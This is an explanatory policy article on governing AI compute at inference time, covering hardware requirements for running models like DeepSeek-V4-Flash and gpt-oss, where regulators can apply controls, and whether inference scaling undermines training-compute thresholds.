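# Compute governance at inference time: what controls on hardware and on deployed models can reach

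## What is inference, and what does controlling compute mean?

Compute governance means controlling artificial intelligence through computing hardware. Governments restrict who may buy AI chips, ask companies to report very large computations, and discuss devices inside chips that would report on their use or limit it. Most of this effort concerns training, the computation that produces a model. Inference is running the trained model to get answers, code or images. Every chatbot reply is inference, and so is every step of an automated coding agent. Training and inference place different demands on hardware, so a control that works on one may not work on the other.

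### One model, from training to daily use

DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which software combines with the text so far to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one. Training sets the weights. In the first stage, pre-training, the model predicts each token in a large body of text while an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. DeepSeek (2026) reports that V4-Flash was pre-trained on 32 trillion tokens.

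Post-training makes the resulting model useful. DeepSeek first made separate specialist versions for mathematics, coding, agent work and following instructions. It trained each specialist on good examples and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and the algorithm makes high-scoring ones more likely. Finally, it used distillation to train a single model to imitate all the specialists. Producing the answers for reinforcement learning requires running the model, so even the training of V4-Flash involved a good deal of inference.

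DeepSeek released its V4 models on 24 April 2026, according to OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4 Is Earning Agentic Token Share*. A company can keep a model's weights in data centres it owns or rents and sell access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send text to the model and get text back. It can also make the model open-weight by publishing the weights, which anyone may then download and run on suitable hardware. DeepSeek did both. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their strongest models only through an API.

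After release, the model can run at very different scales. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes tests on one server with four AMD MI250s, which are accelerators (chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI) that AMD launched in 2021. The server produced about 1,300 tokens per second while running 64 requests at once. TechNode reported that V4-Flash processed 7.22 trillion tokens in the week to 2 August on OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests to many companies' models.

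### Counting the computation

Compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. As a rule of thumb for most language models, running one token through the model, called a forward pass, takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token, because the forward pass is followed by a backward pass, which traces the error back through the layers and calculates how to change each weight. These two calculations are each roughly the size of the forward pass, so together they add about 4 FLOP.

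"Active" matters because many current models use only part of themselves at a time. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, but a routing step selects about 13 billion of them for any given token. So:

- Pre-training: 6 × 13 billion × 32 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Inference: 2 × 13 billion = 26 billion FLOP per token.
- Break-even: 2.5 × 10²⁴ ÷ 26 billion ≈ 96 trillion tokens.

Under these rules, the size of the model cancels out, so any model has used more compute for inference than for training once it has processed more than three times as many tokens as it trained on.

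At 7.22 trillion tokens a week, V4-Flash would reach that total in about 13 weeks on OpenRouter alone. TechNode also reported 8 trillion tokens in one day on OpenCode, a coding tool. At that rate, it would take 12 days, but free trials made up 5 trillion of those tokens and the day was probably unusual.

These estimates are too short because they don't account for the reuse of stored results. An agent often resends its whole conversation at every step, and a deployer can store the intermediate results for the repeated part and skip most of the work. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces DeepSeek's figures for one day in February 2025, when its V3 and R1 models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. Stored results covered 342 billion of the input tokens, so 434 billion tokens, or 56% of the total, needed a full forward pass. If the same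 share held for V4-Flash, the estimate would rise from 13 weeks to about 24.

That day's figures also allow a check against a whole company's traffic. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (DeepSeek, 2024), so its break-even point is 44.4 trillion. R1 has the same architecture, and at 434 billion tokens a day the two models together would pass that point in a little over 100 days. This estimate is rough because the rule leaves out post-training and the compute used to relate each token to the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text. But "within months" looks right for a popular model.

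### Inference that no customer sees

That comparison counts only the final training run, and developers spend most of their research compute elsewhere. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final runs' share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% for its competitor MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, unreleased models and synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another. These are shares of money, and the shares of FLOP would differ because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do. If DeepSeek's spending is at all similar, serving V4-Flash would take several times longer to overtake the full cost of developing it.

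Some of that research spending goes to inference. A laboratory runs models to write training data, generate answers for reinforcement learning and test what it has built. A rule that covers only products on the market would miss this internal use. A meter on an accelerator might show that the chip is running a model, but the same readings would fit either a customer's question or a batch of synthetic training data.

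Relatedly, estimates of how much of the world's AI computation is inference differ because they cover different kinds of company. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload, and one from Google that inference used 60% of its machine-learning energy between 2019 and 2021. The leading laboratories devote a smaller share to inference. OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between research and serving users, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Epoch AI also infers from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute that year and $2.7 billion on inference. A cloud company's customers mostly use models, while a frontier laboratory also develops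 them. Epoch AI estimates that the leading laboratories together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute.

### Why compute became a target, and what inference does to the case

The founding statement of compute governance is the 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues. Their starting point is that AI needs data, algorithms and compute, and that the first two copy easily. Once somebody has published an algorithm, no one can take it back. Compute is physical, and the paper gives it four properties that make it governable:

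- It is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators draws more than 25 megawatts, and it needs a building and cooling to match.
- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others off it, and two users cannot use the same capacity at the same time.
- It is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and connections.
- Few firms make it. One company, TSMC, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, with machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

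The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adopts the idea, repeating all four properties and adding a fifth, that frontier AI requires compute. Laws have mostly applied the idea by setting thresholds on training computation. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes the result as governance of training, which regulates the trained model and places duties on its developer.

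Inference is still detectable when it serves millions of people, but not when it is small-scale. The AMD server described earlier would need about 2,300 years to write 96 trillion tokens, so a mass service still needs data centres that a satellite can photograph. But someone who wants one working copy needs only one server, which looks like any other server. Sastry and colleagues estimated that a single copy of a frontier model might need only a few dozen chips, and they expected compute governance to work less well on small deployments, especially where the weights are public.

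Excludability is weaker for inference because inference can run on a wider range of hardware. A government can deny a buyer the newest accelerators, but the buyer can still run a downloaded model on older ones, or on consumer machines if the model is small enough. In that last case, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers it likely infeasible to bring all the relevant hardware under control. The same paper distinguishes between running a model at all and running it efficiently. If consumer hardware is much slower, restricting data-centre chips still puts the buyer at a disadvantage, and how much depends on the model's memory and bandwidth requirements.

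Quantifiability also suffers. Chips are as easy to count as before, but the count is less informative. A training run has a total once it ends, whereas inference has no natural end, and the total for a model mixes millions of harmless requests with the few that a regulator would care about. The amount of work done per FLOP also keeps changing. DeepSeek reports that, on a text of a million tokens, the larger V4-Pro model needs 27% of the FLOP per token that its predecessor V3.2 needed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports in a November 2026 finding that the capacity of the world's stock of chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

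Of the properties that make compute governable, concentration still holds most clearly. Only a few companies make advanced chips, though Nvidia now has more competition. Epoch AI credits Nvidia with a little over 60% of total AI computing capacity, and Google and Amazon with much of the rest. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Concentrated ownership helps a regulator reach large-scale inference through these companies, but it doesn't help with hardware already in private hands.

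### Where a control can act, and on whom

A control on inference can act on the chip, on the compute provider or on the deployed model.

Controls on the chip include export licences, which determine where an accelerator may go, and hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features of the chip or server that report on or restrict its use. These controls can bind whoever holds the chip, regardless of which model it runs. Many do not exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates a tamper-resistant operation counter inside the chip as still in need of research and development.

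A compute provider rents out accelerators or serves models from its data centres. It knows from its billing records who pays, how many chips they use and for how long, and it can cut a customer off. Ansari rates monitoring through such records as deployable now. Providers are in a strong position when inference is large-scale. Epoch AI notes that even OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) likewise suggests that the need for cloud access could be used to control heavy inference, for instance through identity checks on customers, but it also describes a shift towards local and privately controlled machines, where this control weakens.

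Controls on the deployed model operate in the software around the weights: filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who may have an account, logs, and outside audits. These are the only controls that deal directly with what the model is doing, but they last only as long as the party running the model keeps them on.

Responsibilities are divided among four parties. The developer trains the model, the deployer runs it for users, the compute provider supplies the machines, and the user sends the requests. One company can fill several of these roles. DeepSeek develops V4-Flash and deploys it through its own API, but another company can download the weights, rent accelerators from a cloud provider and offer the model to its own customers without DeepSeek's involvement. Ansari also identifies the fine-tuner, who trains a finished model further. The fine-tuner acts as the developer of a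 new version and may remove safeguards that the first developer put in.

One person can also hold several of these roles. Someone who runs V4-Flash on a private server is the deployer, compute provider and user at once, and no other party handles the request or the answer. To affect that use, a regulator has to act before the weights are released or before that person gets the hardware, or else find the server.

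## What hardware does a model need once it is trained?

OpenAI used 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 accelerators to train gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A single H100 would have taken 240 years to train the model, but it can run the trained model by itself. Whether a machine can run a model depends mostly on how much memory the machine has. How fast it answers one user depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second the chip can read from its memory. The speed of arithmetic and of the links between chips matters more when many people share the hardware.

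### Reading the prompt, then writing the answer

A model handles each request in two phases. In the first, prefill, it processes the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can fetch a block of weights from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens together. Arithmetic speed usually limits prefill. In the second phase, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to fetch the weights again for every token, and fetching takes most of the time.

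Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, point out that chips built for training handle prefill well, because it resembles training, but are poorly suited to decode. By a rough calculation, decoding for a single user takes about 1 FLOP for each byte read, assuming 2 FLOP per active parameter and two bytes per weight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the H100 at 989 trillion FLOP per second and 3.35 trillion bytes per second of memory bandwidth, which is 295 FLOP per byte. An H100 decoding for one user therefore uses about a third of 1% of its arithmetic capacity.

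Large deployers often process prompts and generate output on different machines. The SGLang team ran DeepSeek's model this way on 96 H100s, using its own serving software (LMSYS, *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism*, 2025). With 2,000-token prompts, the system reached 52,300 input tokens and 22,300 output tokens per second per eight-GPU server.

### How much memory a model takes

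A model's weights take up memory equal to the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each needs 140 GB. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates that training the same model takes about 560 GB. Training needs more memory because the algorithm also stores a correction for every weight and running averages of past corrections.

Quantisation reduces the requirement by storing each weight in fewer bits. OpenAI post-trained both gpt-oss models with most of their weights at 4.25 bits, a little over half a byte. The results for three models of very different sizes are:

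- gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion parameters and takes 13.7 GB. OpenAI gives 16 GB of memory as enough to run it, which many laptops have.
- gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters and takes 65.3 GB, so it fits on one 80 GB accelerator. At two bytes per parameter it would need 234 GB.
- DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters at one byte each and takes 671 GB. A server with eight H100s has only 640 GB.

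The cloud company CoreWeave used 16 H100s to run DeepSeek-R1 in a benchmark, but only four of Nvidia's newer GB300s.

A running model also needs memory for the text it is processing. To relate a new token to the earlier ones, each layer uses two sets of numbers for every earlier token, called keys and values. The software stores these in the KV cache to avoid recalculating them at each step, and the cache grows with the length of the text.

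The size of this cache depends on the model's design. In gpt-oss-120b, each layer stores keys and values for 8 attention heads of 64 numbers each. At two bytes per number, each layer needs 2 × 8 × 64 × 2 = 2,048 bytes per token. Half of the 36 layers attend only to the last 128 tokens, so the cache keeps growing only in the other 18, by a combined 37 KB per token. A conversation at the model's limit of 131,072 tokens takes 4.8 GB.

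DeepSeek compresses the keys and values before storing them. Based on the settings listed in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 0528*, R1 stores 576 numbers per token in each of 61 layers, or 70 KB per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figure for V3, the model on which R1 is based, and 516 KB for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. At 128,000 tokens, a single conversation takes up 9 GB with R1 and 66 GB with Llama.

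### How fast it can answer one person

If fetching the weights is the bottleneck, the highest possible speed is:

Tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

If a model uses all its weights for every token, the chip reads the whole model each time. The chip reads less for the three models above because, like V4-Flash, they are mixture-of-experts models, in which a routing step picks a few blocks of weights, called experts, for each token. gpt-oss-120b uses 4 of the 128 experts in each layer. Those experts account for 3.6 billion of its 5.1 billion active parameters and take 1.9 GB at 4.25 bits each. The other 1.5 billion take 3.1 GB at two bytes each, a format inferred from the size of the published file. The chip reads about 5 GB per token in total. The same calculation gives 3.7 GB for gpt-oss-20b and 37 GB for DeepSeek-R1.

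The table applies the formula to hardware from a laptop to a data centre. The bandwidth of ordinary memory modules comes from Ma and Patterson, who call their figures ballpark. The bandwidth of Nvidia's Rubin GPU comes from CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU*, and the other GPU figures come from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*.

| Hardware | Memory | Bandwidth | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek-R1 |
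|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, one 16 GB module | 16 GB | 51 GB/s | 14 tokens/s | too large | too large |
| Desktop, two 64 GB modules | 128 GB | 102 GB/s | 28 | 20 | too large |
| Server, twelve 64 GB modules | 768 GB | 612 GB/s | 165 | 120 | 17 |
| Nvidia A100 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 540 | 400 | too large |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 | 670 | too large |
| Nvidia B200 | 192 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 2,200 | 1,600 | too large |
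| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 5,900 | 4,400 | too large |
| Eight Nvidia H200s | 1,128 GB | 38.4 TB/s | – | – | 1,000 |

These are ceilings for short conversations, and real systems fall well below them. *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025) reports 128 tokens per second for gpt-oss-120b and 178 for gpt-oss-20b on H100s, both about a fifth of the theoretical figure. The formula counts only the time needed to read the weights. It leaves out all other delays, including reading the KV cache, which the chip must also do for every token. In a conversation of maximum length, a chip running gpt-oss-120b reads almost as much cache as weights, so the ceiling falls by nearly half.

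Still, the formula explains why mixture-of-experts models have helped private use so much. The computer reads only some of the model's weights for each token, although it must keep them all in memory because any expert may be needed for the next one. If gpt-oss-120b used all its weights for every token, the desktop in the table could produce at most 1.6 tokens per second instead of 20. This design suits ordinary computer memory, which is slow but cheap per gigabyte.

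Quantisation reduces memory use and increases speed. Storing DeepSeek-R1 at half a byte per parameter would halve its size to 336 GB and double every ceiling in its column. However, very strong compression makes the model's answers worse.

### Sharing the weights among many users

A deployer with many users can use the idle arithmetic capacity by batching, which means decoding for many requests together. The chip fetches each weight once and uses it for every request in the batch. Given the ratio above, an H100 could serve almost 300 requests in about the time it takes to fetch the weights for one, at least while each user's KV cache is small.

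Mixture-of-experts models need much larger batches to get the same benefit, because requests are spread across the experts. DeepSeek-R1 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts per layer, so an expert receives one token in 32 on average. Giving each expert 300 tokens therefore takes a batch of more than 9,000. This favours operators with the most traffic. It also favours spreading the experts over many servers, and Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) finds that each server's throughput rises as more servers run the model together.

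In May 2026, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis measured how serving more requests at once affects speed and cost. In its *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*, 36 GPUs handling four simultaneous requests gave each user 286 tokens per second, at a cost of $10.12 per million tokens. With 16,130 simultaneous requests on 32 GPUs, each user got 18 tokens per second, about a sixteenth of the speed, and the cost fell about 250-fold to 4 cents per million tokens.

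Conversations in a batch share the model's weights, but each needs its own KV cache. On an H100, gpt-oss-120b leaves less than 15 GB free, enough for about 30 conversations of 10,000 tokens each after some overhead. On the day in February 2025 described earlier, DeepSeek's service generated 168 billion output tokens at 20 to 22 tokens per second for each user, with an average of 4,989 tokens in the cache, according to Atlas Cloud. This implies roughly 90,000 answers in progress at once and about 32 TB of cache, nearly 50 times the size of the model's weights.

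When a model is spread over many chips, the speed of the links between them also matters, because tokens have to travel to their experts and back at every layer. Zhao and colleagues calculated that links of 50 GB per second would cap DeepSeek-V3 at 67 tokens per second for each user, while links of 900 GB per second would allow about 1,200 in theory. SemiAnalysis compared systems with those two link speeds in practice. The faster links gave 4.4 times as much output per GPU at 125 tokens per second per user, but only 15% more at 25 tokens per second, where the cost per token was nearly equal. So a deployer whose users can tolerate slow answers loses little with slow links.

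### From the newest GPUs to phones

Older data-centre GPUs can still serve large models, but the owner needs many more of them. SemiAnalysis measured DeepSeek-R1 at 45 tokens per second per user and found that each H100 produced 739 tokens per second and each GB300 produced 8,703. A million tokens cost 44 cents on the H100 and 7 cents on the GB300. At 71 tokens per second per user, the GB300's advantage in output grew from 12-fold to 25-fold.

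A single copy of a model can run on increasingly ordinary machines, but large deployers have been moving towards more specialised ones. Ma and Patterson wrote in January 2026 that nobody had yet designed a GPU or TPU (Google's own accelerator) solely for language-model inference. Google has since split its eighth TPU generation into a training chip and an inference chip, the TPU 8i. Tom's Hardware lists the 8i with 20% less computing power than the training chip but about a third more memory and bandwidth. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* also recommends the 8i for post-training and reinforcement learning, which involve running the model a great deal.

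Nvidia's Groq 3 keeps weights in SRAM, a very fast kind of memory on the chip itself, and reads them at 150 TB per second, seven times the speed of a Rubin GPU. But each chip holds only 0.5 GB. A full rack of 256 chips has 128 GB, so gpt-oss-120b would fill half a rack and DeepSeek-R1 would need six racks. Ma and Patterson had already judged SRAM alone insufficient because of its limited capacity, noting that Groq and its competitor Cerebras both had to add external memory to their designs. Nvidia pairs the chips with GPUs. According to Techzine's *Nvidia expands Vera Rubin with Groq 3 LPX for agents*, the GPUs process the context and the Groq chips handle decode. Nvidia announced full production in August 2026. Such a system produces answers very quickly, but it is not the cheapest way to run one private copy of a model.

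Chinese accelerators can also run the largest open models. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) covers Huawei's chips alongside Nvidia's and AMD's, using a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters. It reports a 100-fold improvement in performance within 26 days, which suggests that the first speed measured on a new combination of model and chip is a poor guide to what the hardware can do. The same formulas apply to a Huawei chip as to any other. Export rules partly determine how many such chips China can make or buy.

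Zhao and colleagues report that the complete DeepSeek-V3 ran at nearly 20 tokens per second on a server with one consumer GPU, costing about $10,000. This is slightly faster than the 17 listed in the table for twelve ordinary memory modules, so the server presumably used stronger compression or kept some of the weights in the GPU's faster memory. The price is from 2025, and Ma and Patterson note that memory prices surged in 2026, but a small company or a determined individual could still afford such a server.

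Phones are the most constrained. They lack the power supply and cooling that data-centre memory needs, and they run models with far fewer weights on shorter texts. A model with 4 billion parameters at about half a byte each takes 2.3 GB. On a phone with the same memory module as the laptop in the table, it could produce up to 22 tokens per second.

### How far consumer machines are behind

What those small models can do matters more for governance than how fast they run. Epoch AI's latest measurement, by Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson, found that the best models that fit on one gaming GPU matched the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates the measurement to August 2025, so it is more than a year old.

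They first worked out the largest model that would fit on Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of memory and then cost less than $2,500. After subtracting the KV cache for a text of 8,000 tokens and about 2 GB of overhead, they arrived at about 40 billion parameters with 4-bit weights. The limit for the previous RTX 4090 was 28 billion. They then found the best open-weight models under these limits and fitted one trend line to their scores over time and another to the scores of the best models of any kind. On average, the smaller open models trailed the best models by 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and by 7.3 months on the broader exam MMLU-Pro. The lag was 6.3 months on a composite index by the firm Artificial Analysis and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

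For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024. Seven months later, in July 2025, LG's 32-billion-parameter model EXAONE 4.0 scored 74%.

The true lag is probably longer than the three shorter figures imply, because developers can tune small models for well-known tests. Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, small enough for the phone above, scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, but on MMLU-Pro it scored 52% to Claude's 77%. Open-weight models of all sizes show a similar pattern. *How far behind are open models?* puts them 4 to 6 months behind the best closed models on public benchmarks, but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Epoch AI's own figure for open-weight models of any size is an average lag of four months since January 2026.

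The size limit, on the other hand, looks too strict. Epoch AI allowed 6.6 GiB for the KV cache, based on an older design that uses more memory. gpt-oss-20b needs about 0.2 GB for the same length of text, by the method used above for gpt-oss-120b. Epoch AI also required all the weights to fit in the GPU's memory, which excludes gpt-oss-120b even though a desktop with 128 GB of ordinary memory can run it at a usable speed. Both choices make consumer hardware look less capable than it is. It's hard to say whether they outweigh the effect of tuning for tests, and the answer may have changed since August 2025.

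### Pooling machines over the internet

Several people could combine their machines to run a model that none of them could run alone, but network delay would make it slow. With 4-bit weights, DeepSeek-R1 would need at least 12 RTX 5090s. Suppose each card sits in a different home, holds a twelfth of the layers and passes its result to the next. The message for one token is about 14 KB, which an ordinary broadband connection can carry easily. But if each hop takes 50 milliseconds, a token takes 0.6 seconds to get through all 12 homes, which allows fewer than 2 tokens per second. Dividing the model by experts instead would be slower. SemiAnalysis counts about 120 exchanges between chips per token, which would take 6 seconds at 50 milliseconds each.

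These speeds are rough estimates, and there are ways to raise them. A small helper model can predict several tokens ahead, which the large one then checks in a single pass. The 12 homes could also work on many requests at once, each at a different stage, which would raise the total output without making any single answer faster. That might be acceptable for work with no deadline, such as writing training data. But for one person waiting for an answer, the $10,000 server is about ten times as fast and much less trouble.

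Scattered machines are far more useful when each runs a complete small model than when they split a large one between them. A thousand gaming PCs can work on a thousand separate tasks without exchanging data during the calculation. Together they have plenty of capacity, but they can only run models that fit on a single PC.

### One copy or a whole service

Inference is less tied to specialised chips than training is, in the sense that someone who wants to run one copy of an open-weight model can choose from a wide range of hardware. In early 2025, the $10,000 server gave its one user about the same speed as DeepSeek's own service gave each customer.

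But the service had about 90,000 answers in progress. DeepSeek reports 14,800 output tokens per second from each server of eight H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. That is 740 times the cheap machine's 20 tokens per second. Producing 168 billion tokens a day would take about 97,000 of the cheap machines, at a cost of nearly $1 billion, while DeepSeek used an average of 227 of its own servers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them.

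Speed matters even for a single user when the model has to work for a long time. OpenAI found that gpt-oss-20b used more than 20,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition when set to reason at length. At the laptop's ceiling of 14 tokens per second, one problem takes 24 minutes. On the H100s in *Is GPT-OSS Good?* it would take less than two. An agent that writes a million tokens in sequence needs 14 hours at 20 tokens per second. It needs longer if it also has to read long files, because processing input (prefill) takes computing power that cheap machines lack. Adding machines doesn't help much, since each step has to wait for the one before.

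Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that a shift from training to inference would reduce the need for very large, centralised data centres. That seems right about where the chips have to be, since 90,000 conversations can run in ten buildings as easily as in one, but it doesn't mean that the world needs fewer chips. Ord also points out that if each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same hardware can run only a hundredth as many copies. Control over specialised hardware therefore still strongly affects how many copies an actor can run, how quickly they work and whether the largest models are practical. It has much less effect on whether someone can run a single copy of a model that is already public.

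## How far can inference compute replace training compute, and do the legal thresholds count it?

A training-compute threshold limits a rule to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP and California's SB 53 sets it at 10²⁶. Lawmakers use training compute as a stand-in for what a model can do because developers can estimate it in advance and the most capable models have usually been trained with the most compute. Inference scaling, which means using more computation on each task to get better results from the same weights, weakens the link between training compute and capability.

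### Ord's argument

Toby Ord first set out the problem in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) and revised the argument later that year. It runs as follows:

1. More inference gives better results. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it published a chart of accuracy on a mathematics competition, which rose as the model used more compute on each problem.
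2. The gain is comparable to the gain from more training. Ord equates 10 times as much inference with 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. The earlier version gives a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude (factors of 10): add 0.7 orders of effective pre-training for each order of extra inference.
3. A model can therefore perform well above its training compute. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP gets 10,000 times more inference, which is four orders of magnitude. The rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so it performs like a model trained with about 10²⁷ FLOP.
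4. A threshold on training compute misses this model, although it would cover the larger one.

A developer can use the extra inference for a longer chain of reasoning, which gives the model room to find and correct its mistakes, or for many separate attempts, from which some check picks the best. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one success, and 1,000 attempts almost certainly include one. Repeated attempts work well for a computer program, which software can test, but badly for an essay, because someone still has to find the good draft among 1,000.

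Using ten thousand times more inference on a single task is cheap. Ord assumes an ordinary answer takes about 1,000 tokens, so the scaled-up answer takes 10 million. That costs $4.40 at 44 cents per million tokens, the cost SemiAnalysis measured for DeepSeek-R1 on H100s. The $10,000 private server described earlier would need about six days to generate the answer at 20 tokens per second.

A public service uses more inference compute with every answer it gives. Ord roughly estimates that a GPT-4-level model is trained on 10 trillion tokens. Serving that model would use more compute than training it after about 30 billion ordinary answers, or after 3 million answers of 10 million tokens each. Inference scaling on this level therefore suits someone with a few important problems better than a public service. Ord notes that this could include a person seeking help with a chemical or biological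 weapon. However, extra inference helps most with work that is easy to check, and weapons work is hard to check automatically.

The argument depends on how long the gains continue. Ord accepts that many techniques reach a plateau where more inference no longer helps, but offers OpenAI's o3 as evidence that laboratories are pushing the plateau back, since o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. This is weak evidence because the two are different models, so o3's higher scores also reflect its different training. Ord softened his wording during 2025, from "breaking" the strategy of compute thresholds to "complicating" it. He added in the later version that the most capable models will probably still be those with a lot of training compute, because they benefit from inference scaling too.

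### What the measurements show

Ord's exchange rate draws on work that Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson published at Epoch AI in 2023, before the first reasoning models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) summarises their finding that, on most tasks, two to three extra orders of magnitude of inference compute save about two orders of magnitude of training compute, after which performance levels off. In mathematics and coding, five to six extra orders of magnitude of inference compute save three to four of training compute.

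By these estimates, Ord's 10²⁴ model would perform like a 10²⁶ model on most tasks and could match a 10²⁷ model only in mathematics and coding. But 10²⁶ is already ten times the EU threshold, so regulators would still have a problem even if Ord's example overstates the gain from inference compute.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tests the argument on reasoning models, using public results on four benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and a mathematics competition. It sorts the runs into eight bands by the number of tokens used and averages the ten best scores in each band. Returns to additional tokens diminished for models released in each half-year period. Models with more training compute scored higher at any token budget. Newer models did better with the same number of tokens, and on most benchmarks they could use more tokens before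 their scores stopped rising.

Ruiloba Portilla also estimates how many extra tokens at inference make up for less training compute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens over the whole test, while models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. That is a factor of 14.4, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, though the post reports it as 1.4.

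The correction makes inference a slightly better substitute for training. The exchange rate is consistent with Ord's rule of 0.7, although Ruiloba Portilla takes it as evidence against Ord. The rule implies that saving one order of magnitude of training compute requires 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, which matches the figure in the post, and the corrected figure is lower. The plateau is the evidence against Ord's example. If the 14.4-fold rate held for three steps in a row, about 3,000 times more inference would let a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP match one trained with 10²⁷, but nothing in the data suggests that the rate holds that far.

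Comparing tokens overstates how much compute the smaller model uses, because a smaller model needs fewer FLOP for each token. If developers divide extra training compute evenly between a larger model and more data, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters. Generating 14.4 times as many tokens then takes only 4.6 times as many FLOP. The reduction can be much smaller. By the estimates Ruiloba Portilla uses, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b but has only 1.4 times as many active parameters. For a pair like that, 14.4 times the tokens would take about 10 times the FLOP. So a model just below a threshold can match one trained with ten times the compute by using roughly 5 to 10 times as much inference compute, at least on this test.

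These numbers are tentative for three reasons. Each band contains different models, so the comparison mixes the effects of longer reasoning and newer training methods. Scores can't exceed 100%, so some of the flattening may come from the tests rather than the models. Finally, as Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges, the analysis leaves out repeated attempts with a final check, the method for which Villalobos and Atkinson's largest savings seem most plausible.

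The gains also differ by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared the two gpt-oss models at low and high reasoning effort. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools, the smaller model gained more. In general, the larger model had the advantage on harder tests. Ruiloba Portilla concludes at one point that inference replaces training most effectively on hard, long tasks, but these results suggest the opposite. If small models gain little from extra tokens on hard tasks, inference is the worst substitute for training on those tasks. The result is rough because each model was tested at only two effort levels. If it holds, it would strengthen the case for thresholds, since regulators worry most about hard tasks.

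DeepSeek-R1 already fits part of Ord's description. Caparelli Piochi points out in *The Inference Gap*, a poster at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, that R1 matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1, then a leading model, after training with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the EU threshold. It is unclear how much inference compute contributed to R1's performance, because OpenAI has not published o1's training compute and DeepSeek may simply have trained more efficiently.

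### Inference that trains the next model

Developers can also use inference to make a better model, which needs no extra inference when people use it. Reinforcement learning already works partly like this, because the model has to generate the answers it is trained on.

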